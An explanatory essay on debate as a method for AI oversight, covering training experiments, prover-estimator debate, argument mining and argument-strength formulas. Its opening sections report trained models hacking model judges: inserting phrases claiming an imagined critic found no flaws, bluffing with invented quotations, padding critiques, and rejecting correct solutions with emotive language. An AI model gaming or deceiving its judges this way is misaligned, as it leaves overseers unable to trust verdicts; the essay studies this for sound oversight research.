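In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice said that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 then arrives and is typed first. She left out the cases where the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch or receives it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first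 seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. Alice's solution went on to include an imaginary Bob who "can't find flaws", and the real judge accepted the solution.

Alice's split into 128 cases was right for letters 1 to 7 but left out most of the possibilities for letter 9. A critic can expose an error like this by naming one missing case. In a debate about a different problem, Alice claimed a minimum value that required an equation to have three positive solutions. Bob replied that at her value the equation had only one real solution, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

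The team also suggests that judge hacking spreads so easily because a phrase that fools the judge on one problem probably fools it on many others, while the skill needed to solve a problem is more specific. In line with this, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did.

### Why the critiques had to be short

Bob could hack the judge too. In early experiments with no length limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. A post by members of the team, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The team then penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and training became stable. Bob could still reason privately at any length. The team thinks debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless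 the rules restrict the players.

Short critiques did not make Bob honest. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out real gaps, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to demand that the judge reject the solution.

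The team can accept this because it discards Bob after training and keeps only Alice's first answer. The post compares Bob to a lawyer who makes the strongest case he can, whatever the truth. This is a reasonable way to train Alice, as long as real flaws still persuade the judge more than invented ones. It suits the safety case less well, because the debates there continue while the agent is in use. If Bob could persuade the judge to reject sound papers, the agent would be useless, though not dangerous.

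The limit also restricts honest critics. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, an honest debater could hardly explain an ambiguity in 250 characters. A limit of 150 words is several times longer, but may still be too short to explain a subtle flaw in a long argument.

In a further experiment, the team froze Alice and added a reward missing from the main experiment, which Bob earned for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking or supporting her solution. He improved only slowly. When the team instead rewarded him for classifying solutions as right or wrong himself, he learned to do so reasonably well. Bob could therefore learn to recognise many wrong answers, but had trouble convincing the judge that they were wrong. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. In a similar result without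 training, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability.

### Weaker judges and extra turns

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice quickly hacked this judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts were more reliable, but Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique, even though she too resorted to capitals and accusations. The extra turn had not helped the stronger judge.

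The paper says that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang questions whether this gap is the cause. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the final depth of hacking depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. In two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, one pair was hacked sooner than the other even though its judge had a larger advantage over the model.

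If safety depends on the gap between judge and model, a judge that is good enough for developers today will become unsafe as the models it supervises improve. A good judge might last longer if its own quality is what matters. But in 11 of Wang's 12 combinations the judge was at least as large as the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges supervising strong models. The Google DeepMind experiment can't settle the question either, because weakening the judge also widened the gap.

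### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Alice's accuracy rose too, but Bob learned to call her solutions wrong even when they were correct. Harsh and emotive language persuaded the judge to reject more and more correct solutions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the contrast partly to the difficulty of the problems. The model in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's parameters. Difficulty could matter because Bob is always rewarded for attacking. If most solutions are right, he will find few real errors, and his best way to win will be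 to invent one.

The word limit is probably at least as important. Bob also took over the game in the Google DeepMind team's early runs, before it introduced a limit. Turn order can't be the whole explanation, because Bob spoke last in both experiments. But the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each difference contributed.

Judge hacking by Bob also need not ruin Alice's answers. Even if the judge will probably reject her solution, a better solution may have a slightly higher chance of acceptance, and training can reward that difference. This would explain why her accuracy kept rising in one experiment. But this training signal can fail, as the collapse in the runs without a word limit shows.

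Researchers also disagree about whether Bob needs training. The Google DeepMind team tried frozen critics in preliminary experiments, found them no better than having no critic, and concluded that Bob must learn alongside Alice. Their paper also cites Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating several outputs and keeping the best. They found that adding critiques helped but optimising the critic added little. Choosing among outputs a model already produces is a weaker form of optimisation than training, so their critic may have missed improvements that training would bring. If a fixed critic is enough, much of debate's benefit comes from having a second opinion rather than from training two models against each other.

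### A verdict on the final answer

The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment ruled only on whether Alice's final answer was correct, so a solution with bad reasoning and the right answer was supposed to win. This made the results easy to measure, but it removed part of debate's intended benefit. If Bob finds an error in the reasoning, the judge still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong. To find out, the judge may have to solve the problem alone, which is much harder than checking one step.

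Readers have no answer key for a paper on the minimum wage, so they have to judge its conclusion by the argument for it. The team says the most important next test is to try tasks without checkable answers, and warns that persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder to recognise in those tasks.

This experiment was not recursive, since Alice did not divide her solution into subclaims with an aggregation rule and Bob did not choose a subclaim for the next round. The team came closest in a separate test without a critic, where Alice had to write her solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit. They hoped the judge could check small pieces more easily, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster.

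The team speculates that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The result suggests that dividing an argument into steps doesn't by itself make a judge harder to fool. But it is weak evidence against decomposition in debate, because there was no opponent to attack a bad step and the judge still ruled on the final answer.

The experiment also bears on the first claim of the safety case. The team played versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training against each other, and found that Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly the first quarter of training and Alice after about 40%. This suggests that training had settled, though not necessarily on the best strategies. Accuracy was still 2.6 points lower than when training rewarded correct answers, and the team doesn't know why. In another test, the team instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers, and training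 overrode the instruction. The team notes that this is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### Training with subclaims

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to decompose claims. They used prover-estimator debate, in which the prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of long stories used in earlier debate experiments. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct and ended with a larger model's ruling on a leaf claim.

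Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After every round of debates, the researchers trained Bob to bring his probabilities closer to the larger model's rulings. They updated Alice after every fifth round because, under the theory, Bob should adapt faster. Her reward was higher when she exposed poor estimates and when her subclaims led to the correct answer.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her outputs barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

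In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the leaf claim had no direct connection to the first subclaim. In the minimum-wage example, this would be like Alice going from "the rise reduced teenage employment" to "the two states have similar industries" and then to "one of the states has a large port". The judge could rule correctly on the port without learning anything about employment. Bob's estimates in the sample debate were all close to 50%, although he could read the whole story.

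Drift also makes the reward less informative. If the leaf claim is irrelevant to the original answer, the ruling on it is a nearly random verdict on that answer, and training on it teaches Alice very little. Guan and Hou describe how poor decompositions make the rulings noisier, which worsens Bob's estimates and in turn leaves Alice with even less to learn from.

### A structural problem or a small experiment

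Guan and Hou call this a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not just a matter of scale. An equilibrium may exist that training cannot reach, and Buhl and colleagues list this possibility among the gaps in their safety case. But the experiment is too limited to establish that this is the case.

Guan and Hou list small models, shallow trees and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the failure. The run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds. In a run of 100 rounds, Alice received only about 20 updates, and the training method penalised her for moving away from the original model, so it is not surprising that she barely moved. The reward that the theory guarantees for honesty is also so small that a learner would need far more debates to detect it.

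The debaters behaved almost exactly as they did before training, which also counts against Guan and Hou's conclusion that training led the debaters to strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses. The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that prover-estimator debate was designed to solve. Guan and Hou did not include arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether Alice produced any.

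The drifting subclaims are more informative. The proofs assume that a claim's truth follows from its subclaims by a rule everyone has accepted. Guan and Hou let Alice write her subclaims freely and did not train her directly to keep them relevant, so this assumption failed almost immediately. Larger models would probably write more coherent subclaims, but a coherent decomposition can still omit something important. A reward that doesn't depend on the quality of the decomposition doesn't train a model to improve it.

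As a remedy, they propose building the system in stages. Researchers would first use leaf claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the story. They would then collect decompositions from an untrained model, keep the coherent ones and train Bob on those until his estimates were reliable. With Bob frozen, they would replace free text with a fixed set of claim types, such as "quote evidence", "entails", "contradiction" and "sub-answer", each with fields for Alice to fill in. Comparing this version with free text would show whether structure makes the game easier to learn. They would then train Alice and Bob jointly, and finally run tests with deep trees and hidden flaws.

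Fixed claim types could make drift easier to catch, because a field could require Alice to name the claim that each subclaim supports. The "entails" type is the most useful of the four for judging a decomposition, since it makes the connection between claims a separate claim. In the minimum-wage example, Alice would have to state that her three subclaims entail the conclusion, and Bob could give that statement a low probability. The judge would then decide whether it was true. Ought's participants faced much the same question about film reviews and often missed the gap in the argument.

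Training experiments have so far shown that a short critique can keep a weak judge's verdicts useful when the question has one checkable answer. This is encouraging for critique, but it is not evidence that models can learn to divide an argument well. In the successful experiment, the judge never had to decide whether a set of claims supported a conclusion. In the experiment with subclaims, training broke down before the judge's ability to do this could make a difference.

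## How argument mining recovers the structure of a text

Argument mining turns ordinary prose into an argument graph, with claims as nodes and support or attack relations as links. People can also draw these graphs by hand, but Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* that a detailed graph of a relatively short text can take hundreds or even thousands of hours.

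### From five sentences to a graph

Suppose the economist asks the agent for a short answer about the minimum wage and receives this:

1. I compared employment records from two neighbouring states, one of which raised its minimum wage.
2. The rise reduced teenage employment.
3. Teenage employment fell by 4% relative to the neighbouring state, and the two states had moved in parallel for the previous ten years.
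4. Restaurant owners in the state also reported hiring fewer teenagers.
5. A large factory there closed in the same year, but it employed almost no teenagers.

A mining system begins by separating the argument from the rest of the text and deciding where each component starts and ends. Sentence 1 is background, so the system leaves it out. Sentences 3 and 5 each make two statements, so the system splits them. Some systems also rewrite components to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the factory". The result is six components:

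- **A.** The rise reduced teenage employment.
- **B.** Teenage employment fell by 4% relative to the neighbouring state.
- **C.** Teenage employment in the two states had moved in parallel for the previous ten years.
- **D.** Restaurant owners in the state reported hiring fewer teenagers.
- **E.** A large factory in the state closed in the same year.
- **F.** The factory employed almost no teenagers.

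Next, the system labels A as the claim and the others as premises, which are reasons for or against a claim. In a longer text, a component can be both a claim and a premise if it supports another claim and has premises of its own.

The last step is to link the components. In the simplest scheme, each link is labelled as either support or attack. B, C and D support A, E attacks A, and F attacks E.

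*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into rebuttals and undercuts. Suppose someone argues that the lawn is wet, so it rained. "The lawn isn't wet" is a rebuttal, because it denies the premise. "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut, because it accepts the premise but blocks the step to the conclusion. E is also an undercut, because it accepts that employment fell but offers another explanation. In this scheme, its arrow points to the link between the premises and A. F doesn't deny that the factory closed, so its arrow points to E's link.

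To find the links, their system asks a language model which components support or attack the main conclusion, then asks the same question about each component it has found. It considers only components it hasn't placed yet, so no premise can support itself in a circle. *ARGUS* (Caputo, Greco and La Cava) describes a similar tool that passes the finished graph to a program that computes which arguments prevail.

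### Toulmin's roles and Walton's schemes

The label "premise" doesn't explain how a reason bears on a claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished six roles in an argument, which Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) use in *GroundWork*, a system in which people and language models edit an argument together. In the minimum-wage answer, they would be:

- **Claim:** the rise reduced teenage employment (A).
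- **Grounds**, the evidence for the claim: employment fell relative to the neighbouring state (B).
- **Warrant**, the rule that makes the evidence relevant: if the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel, the rise caused the gap between them. The answer never states this rule.
- **Backing**, which supports the warrant: the two states had moved in parallel for ten years (C).
- **Qualifier**, which limits the claim: the answer has none, but "probably" would be one.
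- **Rebuttal**, a condition under which the claim may not hold: something else reduced employment that year, such as the factory closure (E).

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is therefore close to what Pirozelli and colleagues call an undercut. The simple graph treats C as a separate reason to believe A, but Toulmin's model treats it as a warrant, a reason to trust the step from B to A, so a reader can accept the evidence (B) and still question the warrant. Liao, Li and Chen (2026) note in *Structural Dilemmas and Developmental Pathways of Legal Argument Mining* that researchers often simplify Toulmin's model because the full version is complex and hard to mine.

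The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued argumentation schemes, which are templates for common patterns of reasoning. Each comes with critical questions for testing an argument of that kind. For an argument from expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. For an argument from correlation to cause, they include whether the correlation could be a coincidence and whether a third factor could explain it.

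Critical questions can lead a reader to claims missing from the text. Someone who asked whether the 4% fall could be a coincidence might then ask how many groups the agent had tried before it chose teenagers, which they would not think to ask from the links between the six components alone.

### Linked and convergent premises

Premises are linked if they support a claim only in combination, and convergent if each supports it independently. B and C are linked, because a fall relative to the neighbouring state is weak evidence if the two states were already diverging. D is convergent with them, because B and C would still support the claim if the restaurant owners were wrong.

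Linked premises support a conclusion only together, while convergent premises each add some support separately. A graph that marks this distinction still doesn't fully show how the premises combine. If 99 published papers each support an assumption independently, the graph looks the same whether most of them are needed to establish the assumption or only one. The sensitivity calculation in debate depends on how many are needed.

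Mining systems can attempt to distinguish premises that work jointly from premises that support a conclusion independently. Two raters scored Pirozelli and colleagues' system on this distinction from 1 to 3. The average was 2.85, but the raters gave the same score only 80% of the time, the lowest agreement of the five qualities they judged. The terms are easy to confuse, and the captions to the paper's diagrams call premises that work jointly "convergent", contrary to the definition in its text.

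The best-known corpus of annotated arguments, which Stab and Gurevych (2016) created for *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, does not distinguish conjunctive from cumulative support. They point out that the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts and that theorists disagree about whether a model needs it. They reasoned that a later stage of analysis could add it. Leaving it out is sensible for giving students feedback on their essays, but scores on this corpus are therefore no evidence that a system can tell the two kinds of support apart.

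### Why restoring a premise is interpretation

Writers leave out premises that seem obvious, or that they would rather nobody examined. Philosophers call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme. The step from D to A, for example, needs something more, and several additions would fit:

- Restaurants employ a large share of the state's teenagers.
- The owners hired fewer teenagers because of the rise.
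- If restaurant owners report hiring fewer teenagers after a rise, the rise reduced teenage employment.

A reader could check the first against employment statistics. The second assumes much of what the argument is supposed to show, and the third only restates the step from D to A as a rule. The text doesn't show which one the writer relied on, so restoring the premise takes interpretation as well as extraction. The choice affects how strong the argument looks.

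Pirozelli and colleagues ask a language model to produce plausible missing premises for each link. Many of the results resemble the third kind. For an argument that the causes of the universe are unknowable because nobody can conceive of them, the model twice added the premise that whatever people cannot conceive of is unknowable. For an argument about a guard who saw no thieves, it added three overlapping versions of the premise that a well-trained guard doesn't sleep on duty.

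The raters gave these additions an average of 2.86 out of 3. They judged whether the premises were adequate, missing or redundant, and they accepted alternative readings. Their scores are good evidence that the system's reconstructions are plausible, but not that they match what the writer had in mind.

The minimum-wage answer also depends on the premise that the agent chose to study teenagers before it saw any results. Nothing in the five sentences suggests this premise, so a system would need information about how searching through subgroups can mislead in order to supply it. A system that supplied only everyday assumptions would leave the premise out and still produce a graph that looked complete.

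### How far people agree

Stab and Gurevych's corpus contains 402 English essays from a forum where students get feedback on their writing, often while preparing for language tests. Three annotators followed 31 pages of guidelines and independently marked the same 80 essays. The researchers measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

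Agreement was 0.88 on which sentences contained an essay's main claim, 0.83 on premises, and 0.64 on the intermediate claims that argue for or against the main one. For links, it was 0.71 for support and 0.74 for attack. People therefore found links harder to identify than main claims or premises, but easier than intermediate claims, which they often confused with premises.

The annotators agreed on whether one component supported another for 92% of possible pairs, but this figure is misleading because most pairs have no link. When one annotator marked a support link, another marked the same link only about 60% of the time and otherwise usually saw no link. They disagreed more when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of premises.

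The gap between agreement on components and agreement on links is larger in IAM, a newer corpus. Li, Schlegel and colleagues report agreement of 0.79 on where components begin and end, but 0.57 on which evidence belongs to which claim. When careful readers disagree this often, some of a system's "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the official annotation.

### A parser from 2016

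Stab and Gurevych also built a parser, a program that turns an essay into a graph. One classifier labelled the components, and another examined every ordered pair within a paragraph and decided whether they were linked. The second classifier left 37% of premises without any link, so the researchers added a step that chose all of a paragraph's links together:

maximise Σ_i Σ_j *w*_ij *x*_ij, subject to Σ_j *x*_ij ≤ 1 for every component *i*

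Here *x*_ij is 1 if component *i* supports or attacks component *j*, and 0 otherwise. The constraint allows each component at most one outgoing link, and further constraints rule out cycles. Half of the weight *w*_ij comes from the link classifier, and the other half from signs that *j* is a claim.

The parser was much better at labelling components than at linking them. Both tasks were scored with F1, which combines the share of proposed labels or links that are right with the share of real ones found. On essays the parser had not trained on, its average F1 across the three component types was 82.6 out of 100, compared with 86.8 for people. Its F1 for links was 58.5, compared with 75.5 for people. These scores are for essays in which someone had already marked the components correctly.

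Even the score of 58.5 depends heavily on the format of student essays. A rule that links every component to the first one in its paragraph scores 49.9, because 62% of body paragraphs open with a claim. The test essays contained 98 chains in which one premise supports another, and the parser recovered only 34.7% of them. These chains are the parts of an essay that most resemble the deep trees in recursive debate.

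### Results with language models

Newer systems either prompt a general language model to do the task or fine-tune a model on annotated arguments. Gorur, Rago and Toni prompted general models to decide whether one argument supports or attacks another (*Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*). According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), suitably prompted models can identify such relations significantly better than RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and fine-tuned large models now score best on standard corpora.

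Those comparisons mostly concern single steps. *AMELIA* (2025) criticizes earlier work for this and calls extracting arguments and their relations from large amounts of unstructured text an open problem. A system that scores well when given the right components may do much worse when it has to find them.

Pirozelli and colleagues tested a full pipeline, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini without training them for the task. On 42 textbook arguments averaging about 330 characters, the pipeline identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and found components with an F1 of 75.7. It got 80.6% of the links right, but this figure leaves out arguments in which fewer than two components matched the textbook's.

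It did far worse on the student essays, which are much longer:

| Who produced the graph | Component types, average F1 | Links, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People, with components given | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| Stab and Gurevych's parser, with components given | 82.6 | 58.5 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues' system, with components given | 54.2 | 22.9 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues' system, from the text alone | 13.3 | 0.4 |

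Pirozelli and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to strict scoring, in which a component counts only if its boundaries match the annotation exactly. Strict scoring explains much of the result, since accepting a 60% overlap raised the F1 for finding components in essays from 33 to about 82. But it can't explain a score of 22.9 for links when the system received the correct components. The parser had trained on 322 essays from the same corpus and could learn how its annotators draw links, while the newer system had to follow its own conventions. The parser also considered only pairs within a paragraph, which makes the task easier. The low score is therefore weak evidence about how well language models understand arguments, but it shows that a good result on a short textbook passage may not carry over to a longer text.

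Results on abstracts of medical trials were better. The system's F1 for links was 51.5 when it was given the components and 20.8 when it worked from the text alone. The paper presents the 51.5 as an improvement on an earlier system's 39.7, but the earlier system appears to have had to find the components itself, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Legal texts are also difficult to mine. Liao and colleagues found in their review that current methods are fairly accurate at identifying premises and conclusions, but less accurate at identifying support and attack relations and nested structures in which several statements combine. Prompted and fine-tuned language models did worse than RoBERTa at identifying fine-grained types of legal argument.

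### Why links are harder to find

A system has to label each component once but consider a link between every pair of components, in both directions. With *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, so the six components of the minimum-wage answer give 30, of which five are real. A tree with 31 components has 30 real links out of 930 possible ones.

Wording often shows what kind of component a sentence is, but it is a weaker guide to what that component supports or attacks. "But" in sentence 5 signals an objection without identifying its target. The sentence also doesn't explain why a factory closure matters to teenage employment, so the system needs background information that closures can reduce employment and that this one might have caused the fall in B instead.

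Mistakes in earlier steps also affect the links. If the system merges B and C into one component, the graph cannot show that they are linked premises. If it picks the wrong main claim, several arrows will point to the wrong place even if it has interpreted each sentence correctly.

### How small errors add up

A system that recovers most single links can still be unlikely to recover the whole graph. Suppose an argument has 30 links and a system recovers each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it recovers all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 0.99 per link, the chance is about 74%, and a 90% chance would require about 0.9965 per link. Thirty links is not many, since one of Barnes and Christiano's partial trees for a physics question had around 30 nodes.

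Real errors are correlated, because one misunderstanding can make several links wrong at once. For the same average accuracy, more graphs may therefore be completely right than the calculation suggests. The calculation also ignores links that the system invents.

An imperfect graph can still be useful, because some errors matter much more than others. If the system overlooks D, the minimum-wage argument loses one of two independent lines of support. If it overlooks C, the 4% fall seems to establish the claim without any assumption about how the two states would otherwise have moved. A reader who checked every premise attached to A would then miss the assumption that the comparison depends on. Standard scores count each of these mistakes as one missing link.

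The graph may also change between runs on the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed considerable variation, and suggest generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent. This might remove careless errors, but the most coherent graph of a bad argument may make the argument look better than it is.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The main corpora consist of essays, debates, legal texts, scientific abstracts and online discussions, nearly all written by people. Li, Schlegel and colleagues find that benchmarks strongly favour explicit, well-formed claims, and that systems often fail when a writer only implies a claim. Definitions of "premise", "support" and "attack" also differ between corpora, so a system can learn one set of conventions without learning much about arguments in general.

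*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) retested four older language models on 17 datasets, on the single task of deciding whether a sentence was argumentative. All four scored well on the benchmarks but did worse, to varying degrees, on other datasets, partly because they had learned shortcuts specific to each dataset. Larger models may generalise better, but the retest did not include them.

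Language models could be used to create new corpora that include model-written text, but this would also introduce problems. Li, Schlegel and colleagues report that human reviewers tend to accept a model's quirks when they correct its annotations, and that systems can score higher when the model judging them also produced the labels. Model-written arguments also tend to be more polite and less hedged than human ones.

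The survey lists one corpus of essays written by GPT models, but those models were not trying to defeat an opponent or persuade a judge. A debater trained to win might write "therefore" where nothing follows, present two halves of one argument as independent evidence, or leave its weakest premise unstated. Stab and Gurevych's parser used words such as "therefore" and "because" as clues, and a language model may rely on them too. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need a corpus of debate transcripts from models trained against a judge, with expert labels for both the links the text suggests and the links that hold.

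## Whether explicit argument structure helps a judge

Even a correct argument graph shows only which claims support or attack which others, so a judge still has to weigh the claims to reach a verdict. Researchers in computational argumentation have developed rules for weighing them mechanically, and a few experiments test whether these rules, or the graphs themselves, help models and people judge better.

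### Which arguments survive

Four of the components from the minimum-wage answer are enough for an example:

- **A.** The rise reduced teenage employment.
- **B.** Teenage employment fell by 4% relative to the neighbouring state.
- **E.** A large factory in the state closed in the same year.
- **F.** The factory employed almost no teenagers.

B supports A, E attacks A, and F attacks E. (To keep the graph simple, E attacks A itself here instead of the step from B to A.)

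The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed the best-known way of evaluating such a graph in 1995. His framework contains only arguments and attacks, so B plays no part in it. Its most cautious rule works like this:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Ignore the rejected arguments and start again, until nothing changes.

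F has no attackers, so the rule accepts it and rejects E. That leaves A without an attacker, so the rule accepts A too. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks them, the rule leaves both undecided. Less cautious rules let a reader accept one of the two, but never both.

"Accepted" means only that no surviving argument in the graph attacks the claim. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that such frameworks are poorly suited to judging whether a single premise is plausible. If F were false and nobody challenged it, the rule would still accept A. It would also accept A if the agent had tried fourteen groups before choosing teenagers, because the graph contains no argument about the earlier attempts.

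### Giving each argument a strength

A quantitative semantics gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Every argument starts with a base score for how convincing it is alone. Supporters raise the score and attackers lower it, and both have more effect if they are strong themselves. In a version called DF-QuAD, an argument with base score *v*, supporters of strength *s*₁, *s*₂, … and attackers of strength *t*₁, *t*₂, … has:

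*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)… and *T* = 1 − (1 − *t*₁)(1 − *t*₂)…

strength = *v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *T*) if *S* ≥ *T*, and *v* − *v*(*T* − *S*) if *T* > *S*

*S* is 0 if there are no supporters, and *T* is 0 if there are no attackers.

Suppose the base scores are 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.7 for E and 0.9 for F. Nothing supports or attacks B or F, so they keep their scores. F's attack reduces E's score to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07. A has support of 0.8 and an attack of 0.07, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.865.

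A single mistake in the graph can change this a lot:

| Mistake | Strength of A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.865 |
| The graph leaves out E | 0.900 |
| The graph leaves out F | 0.550 |
| The graph leaves out B | 0.465 |
| F supports E instead of attacking it | 0.415 |

If a program treats claims above 0.5 as true, the last two mistakes reverse its verdict.

The choice of formula also affects the score. An older formula, QuAD, calculates one score from the supporters and another from the attackers, and averages them if an argument has both. With B as its only neighbour, A would score 0.9. If an opponent then added an objection with a strength of zero, QuAD would lower A to 0.7, while DF-QuAD would leave it at 0.9. Formulas also differ on whether several weak attacks can outweigh a strong one, which is the subject of *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation* by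 Doder, Amgoud and Vesic. In DF-QuAD, three attacks of 0.4 combine to 0.78, so they lower a score more than one attack of 0.75.

For oversight, a bigger problem is that DF-QuAD treats every supporter as an independent reason. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 needs all three of its subclaims, and each has a strength of 0.9. The claim scores 0.9995. If one subclaim is found to be false and its strength drops to zero, the claim should fail, but its score only falls to 0.995. To avoid this, someone has to first recognize that the claim needs all three subclaims, then combine them into a single node that fails when any of them fails.

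### Model judges who see only the text

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models weigh arguments as QuAD does when they can't see which arguments support or attack each other. They used 19 online debates, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. They removed the support and attack links that annotators had already marked, and asked four models to rank the arguments in each debate from strongest to weakest. They compared each ranking with the one QuAD produced from those links when every argument had a base score of 0.5.

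With a plain instruction, the average rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.11 on both sets. With three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play. The models did worse on the two longer acts than on the short one. When the task was to list the hidden links, the same worked examples raised the models' F1 score on the online debates from 0.31 to 0.71.

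The researchers then shuffled the arguments without changing the links. With the worked examples, one model's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play, so the model had relied partly on the order in which people spoke.

But a low correlation doesn't show that a model judges badly, because QuAD's ranking ignores what the arguments say. In one of the online debates, about whether random breath tests deter drunk driving, four of the eight arguments tie at 0.5 because no other argument supports or attacks them. One of the four cites a review of international research, and another asserts without evidence how the police catch drunk drivers. Preferring the review doesn't raise a model's correlation with QuAD. The top score, 0.75, goes to the claim that breath tests don't necessarily reduce drunk driving, because one argument supports it and none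 attacks it. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may infer links better.

Models can agree with people about the quality of an argument without using a graph. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. Some of the larger models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, although strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. One gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

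These ratings cover style and coherence as well as reasoning. The speeches had no opponent and the questions had no answer key, so a fluent speech that left out a decisive fact could still get full marks. Five of the best model judges also rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of expert human debaters. A system trained on such ratings could therefore learn to write better speeches without making better arguments.

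### Letting a formula reach the verdict

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses the DF-QuAD formula to decide whether a claim is true. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these two, for seven nodes including the claim. The model then gives each argument a confidence score, and DF-QuAD uses the scores to calculate the strength of the claim. The system calls the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

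They tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three sets, which covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. They tested an eighth model, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. Half of the claims in each set were true. The method was about as accurate as asking the model to reason step by step, but the arguments seem to have contributed very little. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and claim set, the models were right 66.4% of the time when they only stated their confidence in the claim. Accuracy was 66.7% when that confidence was used as the claim's base score and one argument was added on each side. It was about 61% when the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted.

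The main benefit is that a user can see why the system reached its verdict and can change that verdict. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attack with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed the fallacy in the attack could correct the verdict by lowering the score to 0.5. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening an argument in favour of a claim never lowers the claim's score. The proof holds whether or not the user is right, so a mistaken correction has just as much effect. They had not yet tested the system with people, and its usefulness for oversight depends on whether users would find the fallacies.

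### Argument maps and human readers

The best evidence that argument maps help people comes from teaching. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, followed 105 Princeton students who spent a 12-week seminar mapping arguments from philosophy papers. On a logical reasoning test for law school applicants, the students answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly after the seminar than before it. A comparison group of 56 students improved by 0.5 questions. Adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's effect was about 1.5 questions.

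The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, and the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Seminar students spent more than five hours a week on exercises and received individual feedback, so the practice may have helped more than the argument maps did. They also learned to make maps, whereas a judge in a debate would probably receive a finished one.

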